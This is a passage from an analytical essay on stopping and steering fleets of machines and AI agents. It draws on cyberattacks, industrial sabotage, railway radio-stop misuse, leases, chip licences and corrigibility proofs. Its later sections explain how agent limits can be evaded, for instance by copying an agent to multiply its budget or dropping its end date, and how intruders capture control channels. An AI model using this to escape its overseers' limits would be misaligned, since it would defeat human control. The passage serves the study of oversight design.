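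This capture was small, but it took so little skill that the dealership's manager of accounts thought the culprit meant it as a harmless prank. The damage was limited partly because the device acted on the starter, which left people stranded at home or at work. If the device could have stopped a moving car, someone with the same password could have done something much more dangerous.

The drivers were also in a different position from Viasat's or CrowdStrike's customers. The immobiliser protected the dealership from the drivers and gave them no way to refuse an order, though some disconnected their batteries.

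### Why a valid signature didn't help

Signing kept outsiders from commanding some of the botnets, but a signature shows only that someone with the right key signed a file. The machine can't use it to check whether that person was entitled to the key, knew what was in the file, or had tested it.

CNCF TAG Security's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, says the attackers "seem" to have compromised M.E.Doc's update servers, the keys for signing its updates and probably the system that stored its source code. If so, checking the signature on every update would not have made customers any safer.

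Locking the key away would have prevented that kind of theft, but it would not have protected SolarWinds' customers. The intruders altered the program while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then put its genuine signature on the altered version. Update systems that need several keys make theft harder, but they have the same weakness if every keyholder approves a file that someone has already tampered with.

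In other cases, a machine that checked only where its orders came from, by signature or any other means, would have obeyed them. CrowdStrike's faulty rules did come from CrowdStrike, and at Viasat and Stryker the orders came through the management systems that the devices were supposed to obey.

### What staging, rollback and local refusal would have changed

Three other precautions don't depend on who sent the order. A staged rollout sends a change to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if the first group stays healthy. Rollback returns a machine to the last version that worked. Local refusal lets a machine or its owner delay or reject an order. The table gives a judgement of what each might have done in these incidents, based on published accounts.

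| Case | Staged rollout | Rollback | Local refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Little help, because the hidden access was already in place | Only from backups that the malware couldn't reach | Little help, because the updates looked normal |
| SolarWinds | Little help, because the tampered version behaved normally | Would remove the tampered version but not the intruders | Little help, for the same reason as NotPetya |
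| Viasat | Could have limited the attack to the first group of modems | Would have worked if the modem could restore itself | Could have blocked orders to overwrite essential data |
| Stryker | Could have limited the number of devices erased | Only from backups | Could have required a second approval for mass erasure |
| CrowdStrike | Would probably have stopped the error early | Would have worked if the machine could do it alone | Would have protected customers who chose to wait |
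| Texas | Could have limited the number of cars | Staff could re-enable cars, but only after shutting the intruder out | Drivers had none |

Releasing updates in stages works best against failures like CrowdStrike's, which was immediate and obvious. After the outage, the company adopted staging for its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes sending them to successive "rings" of machines, waiting after each ring to collect data on how the machines are doing. The first ring has to be very small, because starting with just 1% of the machines that eventually crashed would still have crashed 85,000 of them.

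Staged rollouts are much less effective against a patient intruder, because a test group is much less likely to reveal a backdoor than a change that breaks machines. A customer who waited a month before installing each M.E.Doc update would still have had the tampered April version when the attack came in late June.

Who enforces the stages also matters. If the schedule is a setting on the console that sends the orders, an intruder who controls the console can switch it off. At Viasat or Stryker, the devices or a separate system would have had to enforce the limit, just as the purchasing company's bank, not its server, enforced the spending limits. A limit of 20 erased devices an hour would be enough to deal with lost phones, and an intruder would need more than five months to erase 80,000.

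A staged rollout also has a drawback, because the machines in the last group keep the flaw that the update is meant to fix, and attackers may need only hours to exploit it. But most organisations don't install fixes instantly anyway, and a rollout of one or two days is fast compared with a median of 43 days. Even for the most urgent fixes, an hour on a small test group seems worthwhile, because CrowdStrike's error crashed machines soon after it reached them.

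Rollback failed at CrowdStrike and Viasat because the affected devices could no longer receive a fix. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty rules didn't help the machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. Viasat's modems couldn't download a repair because they couldn't connect. For rollback to work, each device would have needed to keep its last working version and return to it automatically. But an older version may contain the flaw that the update fixed.

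Local refusal has the most mixed record. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where to install new detection rules, so those who wait can avoid the next bad one. But the NHS organisations that WannaCry infected were free to decide when to update, and they had left a critical fix uninstalled for weeks. A general right to refuse updates protects machines from a bad sender, but it also lets their owners neglect fixes they need. A narrower rule would work better: security fixes install automatically after a short delay, and any order to erase or disable many machines at once is refused unless someone confirms it through a separate channel.

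Dividing the fleet also limited the damage. The attack on Viasat stayed within the section of the KA-SAT network that a subcontractor ran for home customers, and did not affect the government and mobile users whom Viasat managed directly. An attacker who controlled that section's management system controlled only its modems, so Premise 2 applied to the section and not to the whole company.

The purchasing company could likewise try each new buying instruction on ten agents for a day, with the other 990 set to reject it until then. If the instruction came from an intruder or a tired employee, those ten could spend at most $20,000, instead of the whole fleet's $2 million. An order to stop buying could go to all 1,000 at once, because a few hours without new orders would probably do a parts buyer little harm. A company whose machines are dangerous to stop could not make that exception for stop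 orders.

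## Industrial control: when the stop function is itself the target

Refineries, power grids and railways are harder to halt safely than a purchasing agent, because a machine that is dangerous to leave running at one moment can be dangerous to stop at another. Their engineers have designed stop functions for decades, mostly with accidents in mind. Intruders have reached several of those functions, and the results show which designs withstand deliberate misuse.

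### A stop that needs no order

A chemical plant usually has two sets of computers. The control system runs the process from day to day, opening valves and adjusting heaters, while operators watch from a control room. The separate safety instrumented system has its own sensors and controllers, and most of the time it only monitors the process. When it detects dangerous conditions, it either returns the plant to safe levels or shuts it down completely, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*.

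Suppose a tank can safely hold gas at up to 10 bar, and the control system keeps it at 6. If a valve sticks and the pressure climbs to 9, the safety controller cuts the heating and vents the tank. It acts on its own reading without needing approval, so it still works if the control room has lost power or the operator is looking at the wrong screen. An intruder who takes over the control system can raise the pressure only to 9 bar. The purchasing company's bank provided the same protection by enforcing spending limits that the server couldn't raise.

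The protection depends on the two systems failing separately. If they share a sensor and it breaks, both get bad readings. The safety controllers also need new settings occasionally, for example when the plant installs a different tank, so engineers keep a computer that can reprogram them. That computer is a steering channel, even though the safety system works without messages from it.

### Triton

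In August 2017 intruders used such a computer at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. They reached it remotely and tried to reprogram the safety controllers with malware now called Triton, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on an investigation by the security company FireEye. Some controllers detected a fault and entered their safe state, which shut the process down. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) recounts that the shutdown led to an internal inquiry, which found the malware. *Triton Trisis*, a set of teaching notes, attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

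FireEye found that the controllers stopped because their duplicate processors, which check one another's programs, failed that check. E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019) describes the shutdown as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion, but the controllers could not detect an intruder, and there is no sign that the process itself had become dangerous. Stopping was still justified, because the controllers could no longer rely on their own program.

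The main strength of failing towards a safe state is that the designers didn't have to foresee Triton. They only had to decide that a controller with an unexplained fault should stop the plant, and accept some lost production whenever the fault turned out to be harmless.

The refinery was also lucky that the attack shut it down. FireEye judged with "moderate confidence" that the intruders had caused the shutdown inadvertently while developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* (FireEye named no culprit at that stage). If the altered program had passed the check, the refinery could have kept running normally without its protection, and nobody would have noticed until the safety system failed to act in an emergency, perhaps months later.

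The Triton attack therefore supports the case for local safety systems but weakens the claim that they are independent. The safety system it targeted needed no order from the control room, yet someone outside the plant could rewrite it. Plants can reduce this risk by requiring an engineer to turn a physical key on the controller before it accepts a new program. The control room can still monitor the safety system's readings through a one-way data link. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends enforcing such "monitoring only" access with hardware rather than a software setting. Engineers have to walk to the controller to change its program, but this inconvenience seems acceptable because safety limits rarely change.

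### Ukraine, 2015: opening the breakers

A circuit breaker is a switch that cuts the current to a power line. Protective devices open it when they detect a fault, and staff open it for repairs, so it is also a stop function. A regional power company can open breakers at many substations from one control room.

On 23 December 2015 intruders opened breakers in at least 27 substations at three Ukrainian power companies within half an hour, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concluded that malware helped the intruders get in and delay repairs but didn't cause the blackout. The intruders used the companies' own controls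 to open the breakers, much as a dispatcher would, and the breakers worked as designed.

They also damaged the equipment that carried commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers again from the control room. Staff drove out, switched the substations to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported soon after the attack that all customers had power again within three to six hours.

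SANS also distinguishes between losing remote control and having an attacker use it, which matters for any machine on a command channel. Its analyst had seen many power companies temporarily lose remote control without any customer losing power. A breaker that receives no command stays as it is, so a closed breaker keeps supplying electricity. To cause the blackout, someone had to order the breakers to open. On a grid like this, cutting the command channel does far less immediate harm than capturing it, although a company that has lost contact may respond slowly to the next fault.

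SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage's effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, because it was short and affected a small share of customers. But according to CISA, all three companies were still running under constraints two months later.

As one remedy, SANS and E-ISAC suggest letting each workstation control only part of the network, so that one can open breakers in the east and another in the west. An intruder would then gain control of less of the network with each workstation captured. This might not have helped much in Ukraine, where several intruders worked at once and had months to prepare, but they would have had to take over more workstations, giving staff more chances to notice.

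### Poland, 2025: carrying on without contact

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during a spell of cold and snow. They damaged the equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control such sites remotely. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber-incident team, states that the farms lost contact with the grid companies but that the attack did not affect their electricity generation. The German turbines that lost their satellite link in the Viasat attack had also kept running.

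That is good evidence that a wind farm can safely lose its command channel. It is weaker evidence about the risk of an attacker capturing that channel, because the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation and may have chosen other targets. CERT Polska adds that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

In two cases the intruders also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. Continued generation at those sites is less clearly a success, because a farm without a relay appears to run normally until a fault occurs that the relay should have caught. The refinery would have been in the same position if Triton had worked.

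An attack the same morning on a plant that heats about 50,000 people took the opposite form. CERT Polska did not disclose it until August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, plant staff said the intruders had put industrial controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The staff reset the controllers, reloaded the programs from backups and restored the plant before any customer lost heat or electricity.

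The staff at first thought a maintenance contractor had caused the shutdown by mistake, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. By then the reset had wiped the controllers' logs, and the intruders had remained in the network for more than two and a half hours after repairs began. The operators hardly deserve blame, since they had a turbine to restart in midwinter. But a false stop looks much like an ordinary breakdown, and the quickest repair can destroy the evidence of an attack.

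### An emergency stop that anyone can send

In August 1980 a Polish freight train set off without permission near Otłoczyn, towards an oncoming passenger train. The signallers knew a collision was coming but could not stop either train, and 67 people died. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish railway magazine, traces the country's "radio-stop" to that crash. This radio signal makes trains within range brake automatically. Few cases support Premise 1 more strongly, because the signallers saw the danger in time and lacked only a channel to the trains.

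The signal is unencrypted and needs no password, so anyone with a suitable radio can send it. On the night of 25 August 2023 somebody sent it near Szczecin, delaying more than 20 services, and the Russian national anthem played over railway radios. False signals continued in other regions over the weekend. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed. Another 25 had stopped by early afternoon on the following Tuesday.

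*Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, over some of the signals. A deputy interior minister saw the signals as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The security website Niebezpiecznik thought "pranks" was a better word and pointed out that nobody had needed to hack anything.

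An open stop channel like this one is bound to attract misuse, and Poland has unusually good figures for comparing the misuse with the benefit. The state audit office found that radio-stop prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses over the same period, or about 32 for each accident prevented.

PKP PLK's chief executive said that false stops on this railway delay passenger trains by between less than a minute and just under twenty minutes, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. If each false stop held up five trains, each carrying 200 passengers, for a quarter of an hour, 32 of them would waste about 8,000 hours of passengers' time. Most people would accept that to prevent a collision. Not all of the 58 accidents would have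 been collisions, and the audit office's count depends on judging what would otherwise have happened, but the channel would still look worthwhile even if only a few of them had been serious.

False alarms cause little disruption partly because the train stops first, and the signaller and driver then speak to each other to check whether the alarm was genuine. The check therefore delays only the restart. If the alarm was false, the train moves off within minutes, as the chief executive explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. At the heating plant, by contrast, the intruders could lock the controllers in their stopped state, which made a false stop much harder to undo.

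Some false stops may be dangerous even if the average one is not. PKP PLK's head said that false signals never affect safety. But in April 2025 Poland's internal security agency announced the arrest of a man who it said had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, creating a risk of a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). The rail regulator has also reported that thieves stop freight trains to steal fuel and gravel. A stop at a random point on open track probably does little harm, but these people chose where the trains stopped.

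Misuse has also persisted. The regulator counted between 482 and 709 unauthorised signals every year from 2018 to 2022, and the audit office had already complained that railway guards rarely caught the senders. The lasting remedy is digital radio, which can restrict the alarm to authorised users. The infrastructure ministry told parliament that the old signal must stay until the digital system works and that it could give no completion date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The project covers about 13,800 km of line. By February 2026 digital radio reached about 1,500 km, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026).

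The slow changeover is frustrating, but switching off the open signal early would be worse, because a train whose radio couldn't receive the new alarm would be as hard to stop as the two at Otłoczyn.

### Is stopping always safe?

Radio-stop works as well as it does because a stationary train is usually safer than a moving one. Many proposals for emergency stops assume the same of machines in general. The table shows whether this holds for several systems.

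| System | What a sudden stop does | What it should do if it loses outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery unit | Loses production; can be dangerous if parts stop in the wrong order | Run within local limits, and shut down in a set order if they fail |
| Train | Causes delays; can be dangerous on a bridge or in a tunnel | Slow or stop, then check by voice |
| One wind farm | Loses output that other plants can usually replace | Keep generating under local control |
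| National grid | Causes a blackout that may take hours or days to end | Keep supplying, and isolate only the faulty part |
| Airliner in flight | Has no stopped state in the air | Keep flying and land |
| Hospital ventilator | Can kill the patient within minutes | Keep breathing for the patient on battery power and sound an alarm |

On a power grid, a stop order that is safe for any single machine can be dangerous when a central channel sends it to all of them. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Other power stations can cover for one wind farm, and Poland could have managed without 30. But if enough of them stop together, the remaining stations may be unable to cope and may disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

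A hospital has no single safe state. A faulty radiotherapy machine should switch off its beam at once, while a ventilator must keep working. Even two identical drug pumps may need different treatment, because interrupting a patient's painkillers is unpleasant but interrupting a drug that keeps blood pressure up may be fatal. Someone who knows the patients has to make that choice, and a person at a distant console usually doesn't know them.

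A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to its safe state, which normally means stopping, as the refinery's safety controllers did. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, perhaps less well, because backup parts take over or because the job never depended on the part that failed. In some airliners, if one part of the automatic landing system fails close to the ground, the others complete the landing. Simpler landing systems disconnect and return control to the pilot, which is acceptable only if the pilot has time to take over.

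Fail-operational design costs more because it needs spare equipment and a way to tell which part has failed. The spares may also share a flaw. Three computers running the same program can all crash on the same bad update, as millions of Windows machines did in July 2024. A system built to keep running after a failure is also harder for its owner to stop, which helps an intruder who has already changed its instructions.

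Stopping is not always safe, but aircraft and hospitals should still have stop functions. A pilot can shut down a burning engine because the other one keeps the aircraft flying. Stop functions in these systems need to shut down only one part, and something else has to take over that part's work.

### Someone has to take over

That something is often a person. The Ukrainian companies restored power quickly because they still had equipment that worked by hand and crews who could reach the substations. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. A company that replaces its field crews with remote controls saves money every year, but may not realize it has lost the ability to restore power by hand until the controls fail.

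Recovery time depends as much on the number of sites as on the skill of the crews. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs an hour to reach and restart a substation. They can restore 27 substations in three hours, but 270 would take 27 hours. An intruder can open ten times as many breakers with little extra effort, while the repair takes nine times as long unless the company can borrow crews from neighbouring companies.

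Staff also need practice, because they may never have run an automatic system by hand. CISA advises companies to write and rehearse plans for running or shutting down their processes safely, on the assumption that their own control system is actively working against them. This is harder than a drill for a power cut, when the screens go dark, because an intruder may leave the screens on but showing false readings, and staff have to decide when to stop trusting them. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and isolate suspect machines.

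A manual fallback also needs things prepared in advance, such as clean copies of the controllers' programs. The Polish heating plant had these copies, so its operators could wipe the locked controllers and start again. If the only copies had been on a server the intruders could reach, the same staff might have spent days rebuilding the programs while the turbine stood idle.

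## Agents that limit themselves or expire

The Polish wind farms and the Saudi refinery's safety controllers responded correctly without a message from outside because engineers had decided in advance how they should respond. An agent's owner can also set limits in advance, such as how long the agent works, how much it spends and what it can access.

### Five kinds of limit

A fixed end date stops an agent at a set time, just as the police file uninstalled Emotet when each computer's own clock reached the chosen date. A budget stops an agent once it has used a set amount of money, actions or computing. A narrow scope limits what an agent can do, such as allowing the purchasing agents to buy only from listed suppliers.

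With a lease or a dead man's switch, by contrast, the agent needs outside contact to continue. A lease lapses unless someone renews it. A dead man's switch stops a machine when contact is lost, like the handle a train driver must hold down. The two overlap, since a lease of a few seconds behaves much like a dead man's switch. But renewing a lease grants permission for a further period, while the signal that holds off a dead man's switch may show only that the link works.

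| Design | What it has to trust | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | A clock that the agent can't change | Harm before the date |
| Budget | A counter that records every action | Harm that costs little, such as leaking a price list |
| Narrow scope | A gatekeeper outside the agent, such as a bank | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Lease | A clock and an honest issuer | Harm during the current term, or later if an intruder controls the issuer |
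| Dead man's switch | A signal that nobody can fake | Harm while the link is working |

### What an hour's permission buys

Suppose the purchasing company gives each agent permission to work for 60 minutes, and each agent asks for a renewal every 30 minutes. An agent that renews at noon can work until 1 p.m., and at 12.30 it gets permission until 1.30. Each agent always has between 30 and 60 minutes left.

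If staff order an agent to stop and the order gets lost, they can still refuse its next lease renewal. The agent then keeps working for 45 minutes on average and 60 at most. An order that arrives would stop it in seconds, but the lease expires even when no order can get through.

The drawback is that agents also halt when the renewal service breaks down. An outage of less than 30 minutes halts none of them, as long as they keep trying to renew until the service returns. An outage of more than 60 minutes halts all 1,000. For outages between 30 and 60 minutes, the number depends on when each agent last renewed. If renewals are spread evenly, a 45-minute outage halts 500.

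In general, if permission lasts *T* minutes and agents renew every *R* minutes, an agent that misses a stop order can act for at most *T* more minutes, and no agent halts in an outage shorter than *T − R*. The company could therefore keep its agents running through longer outages by having them renew more often. If they renewed every five minutes, none would halt in an outage of less than 55 minutes, and an agent that missed a stop order would still halt within 60. However, the service would have to handle six times as many requests, and the average delay before such an agent halted would rise from 45 minutes to 57.5.

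The lease doesn't replace the spending limit, because a fast agent can spend its whole daily $2,000 in the first minute of the hour. The lease also does little about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. With renewals every 30 minutes, 1,000 agents make 2,000 requests an hour. If a person spent one minute on each, the company would need about 33 people doing nothing else. A program will probably grant the renewals instead, so a renewal shows only that the program is running and that nobody has told it to refuse.

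One way around this is to make permission lapse only after an alarm. At OpenAI, for example, responders have to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

An intruder who captures the issuer can halt the whole fleet within an hour or keep it running. But if renewals carry no instructions, the intruder can't tell the agents what to buy. A lease therefore makes the channel less powerful without removing it.

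Without a cap on the total time, the intruder can keep renewing indefinitely. If the bank closes each agent's account after five days, whatever the issuer does, the intruder gets five days at most. Someone then has to open new accounts, but each agent needs only 73 a year, compared with 17,520 renewals, so it becomes practical for a person to check each one carefully.

### Worms with end dates

Some of the best-known agents with end dates are worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Sobig.F, which flooded email systems in August 2003, was programmed to stop spreading on 10 September. The date applied to the emails it sent but not to its attempts to download more software. Earlier versions of Sobig had also expired, and new ones had replaced them.

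Welchia appeared in the same month. It tried to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the Microsoft fix that blocked it, and it was set to delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004. Its traffic overloaded many of the networks it was supposedly protecting. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had an end date of 24 June 2012. When researchers discovered it two years before that date, it had already spread to tens of thousands of computers, many outside Iran.

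An end date in the code is included in every copy and takes effect without a message. But the dates in these worms did not prevent the harm done before them, and anyone able to edit a copy could remove the date.

### Landmines that switch themselves off

A landmine is much simpler than an AI agent, but it poses the same problem: it can keep working after its owner has gone. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, self-deactivation, which disables it when a vital component such as a battery runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

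Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still be active after 120 days. If 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them.

Two moderately reliable mechanisms can together meet a strict standard, but only if they fail for different reasons. A mine's self-destruct device has to work at the right moment. A battery is a good backup because a mine that needs power becomes inactive when the battery runs out, without any other device having to work. For the same reason, a password that expires is probably a more reliable way to limit an AI agent than a program that has to delete itself.

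These rates are design requirements, not measurements from minefields. A mine that meets them can still kill someone on its first day, and a mine with a flat battery still contains explosive that someone has to clear. Most countries have since joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

The protocol exempts hand-laid mines from these rules if they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. If an enemy captures the area, the army that laid the mines doesn't have to guard or clear them for as long as it is unable to. The enemy must then protect civilians from the mines, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", so civilians' safety depends on how well the enemy guards mines that have no expiry date. A company that exempted its most closely supervised agents from expiry would run a similar risk if someone else took control of them.

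Another rule concerns anti-handling devices, which set off a mine if someone tampers with it. It prohibits a self-deactivating mine from having one that can still work after the mine has stopped working. Sobig.F's downloader would have broken a similar rule because it had no end date.

### Operating licences for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on each data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licence lapsed, wherever it was.

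CNAS points out that many of the necessary features already exist on commercial chips, but few could withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that such a design should rely on permission lapsing because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. Petrie's version puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, each with its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, goes up with each valid licence and goes down by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing a job that the chip needs. This combines a lease with a budget, and the chip can count its own operations instead of relying on a clock.

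The issuer remains the weak point. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would be permanently useless, so backups are essential. Chips would also run out of licences if the network went down, so Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, although a longer licence also means that a thief can use a stolen chip for longer.

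*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a similar licence for AI agents, with a budget and an expiry date, and adds a hardware limit that no licence can exceed. This limit stops an issuer from granting one enormous licence, but whoever holds the key can keep granting small ones unless the hardware also limits the total across all licences.

None of this is close to general use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that enforcement on the chip was among the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari also cites an estimate that, once the new controls are developed, it would take four more years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five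 and a half to eight years including development.

Older chips would still be a problem after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without these controls will stay in service for a substantial period, so someone could use one to avoid a licence. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip also disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes slowing the AI work instead. That seems a better safe state for a chip that a hospital shares with an AI company, although a slowed agent can still do harm.

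The US Congress has meanwhile concentrated on locating chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let them do this through site audits, company certifications or signals that verify a chip's location. Nvidia opposes off switches and "backdoors". The bill's supporters stress that it doesn't require an off switch, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring one.

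Even tracking has met resistance. The chip industry's trade association called it "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but a congressman who co-sponsored the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). By 4 December 2026, the bill was set to become part of the annual defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If it passes, the government may learn that a chip has reached the wrong country, but the law would not require the chip to stop working there.

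### What a finite horizon proves

An agent with a short life may also be easier to check. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies agents that accept correction and shutdown. The paper starts from the fact that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave.

The proof relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish. An agent could be designed to run a program and take a forbidden action only if that program finishes. A checker that could always predict whether such an agent would take the action could also tell whether any program finishes, so no universal checker can exist. People can still prove things about particular, simpler agents.

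The problem becomes manageable if the checker looks only at the agent's first *H* steps, a "finite horizon". It can simulate those steps many times and count how often the agent breaks the rules. Nayebi proves that a computer can do this in a reasonable time, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that breaks the rules in a fifth of its runs would usually pass.

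A company could set a stricter standard by requiring about 3,000 runs without a violation, which would give it 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 agents would average one violation each time they all did the job.

The check also depends on the simulation matching the real world, and it covers nothing after step *H*, so an agent that passes for 1,000 steps could do anything on the next one. Nayebi limits the length of the check, not the agent's life, but an owner could do both by shutting the agent down at step *H*. A replacement that took over the old agent's notes and unfinished jobs would need a new check, because it would start from a different position.

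Nayebi also proposes a way to build agents that are safer to begin with. Each agent has five aims in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation over *T* rounds of work, even if the agent has learned these aims imperfectly. The limit is proportional to the agent's errors multiplied by

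*1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹*,

where *γ*, a number below one, is the weight that the agent gives to the next round compared with this one. If *γ* is one half, the sum is 1 for a single round, 1,023 for ten rounds and more than a million for twenty. The errors would have to be tiny for the limit to mean anything after twenty rounds. An actual agent might do much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is far stronger for agents with short lives.

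### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

People who depend on an agent that needs permission to continue can be stranded when the permission doesn't come. Waymo's driverless taxis are a similar case, although they had not expired. When a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of them stopped to wait for help.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers. Its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

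In *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, an average of about two stoppages per car. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars.

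According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The full effect on emergency services may have been greater, as San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's own records couldn't give a complete picture.

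Each request for confirmation was sensible on its own. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. But the blackout created hundreds of uncertain situations at once, and the available help could not keep up. A lease has a similar weakness, because an emergency may interrupt renewals just when people most need the agents.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so they could make more decisions themselves. It also kept central control, which had been useful that day. When officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, which is much safer than stopping in a traffic lane. It then brought them back to its depots in waves.

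The end of a lease could work the same way. When a purchasing agent's permission runs out, it could stop placing new orders but still arrange delivery for those it had already paid for. If this took up to ten minutes, an agent that missed a stop order would stay active for at most 70 minutes instead of 60, and could make new purchases only in the first 60. Even a gradual stop would be wrong for a machine that keeps a patient alive, so it makes more sense to limit what the machine can do than how long it runs.

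### New dangers and copies

Critics of fixed limits point out that nobody can set a limit for a danger they haven't thought of. This is a serious problem for narrow scope, since a list of approved suppliers gives no protection if one of them turns dishonest. Budgets and end dates are less affected because they cap harm whatever its cause. The purchasing company can be sure that an agent can't spend more than $10,000, even if it doesn't know why the agent has gone wrong.

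A limit only works for harm that it measures. An agent that emails one supplier's confidential prices to another spends nothing, so a spending limit would not stop it, and a five-day end date would not help if the agent sent the email on the first morning. If staff discovered that all 1,000 agents were doing this, they would want to stop them immediately. So Premise 1, that a channel stops harm the limits would miss, still holds even when the limits are well designed.

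Limits and end dates can also fail when an agent is copied. If an agent with a daily limit of $2,000 can start ten more with the same limit, the eleven agents have a combined limit of $22,000. An end date in one agent's settings may not apply to a copy that someone starts elsewhere with new settings. Nayebi avoids this problem in the proof by assuming that every agent passes its five aims on unchanged to any agent it starts. The assumption is reasonable if the owner controls how new agents start, but an intruder would have no reason to keep the aims unchanged.

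A better approach is to attach the limit to something the agent needs. Eleven agents that share one bank account with a daily limit of $2,000 can spend only $2,000 a day between them, and if they all use a password that expires on Friday, they all lose access then. Petrie's chip licences work this way too. Each licence is valid only for a random number generated by one circuit, so a copy won't work on another chip.

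This protection works only where the owner controls those resources. A copy that runs on someone else's computer and spends someone else's money is outside all of the owner's limits, and only the people who control that computer or money can stop it.

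## AI agents: how they are stopped and steered now

Most AI agents need other people's computers for as long as they run. The company's purchasing agents rely on a bank account, access to suppliers' websites, and a language model that probably runs on its maker's servers. Whoever controls one of these can interfere with the agents, even if the company never installed a kill switch.

### Six channels into one agent

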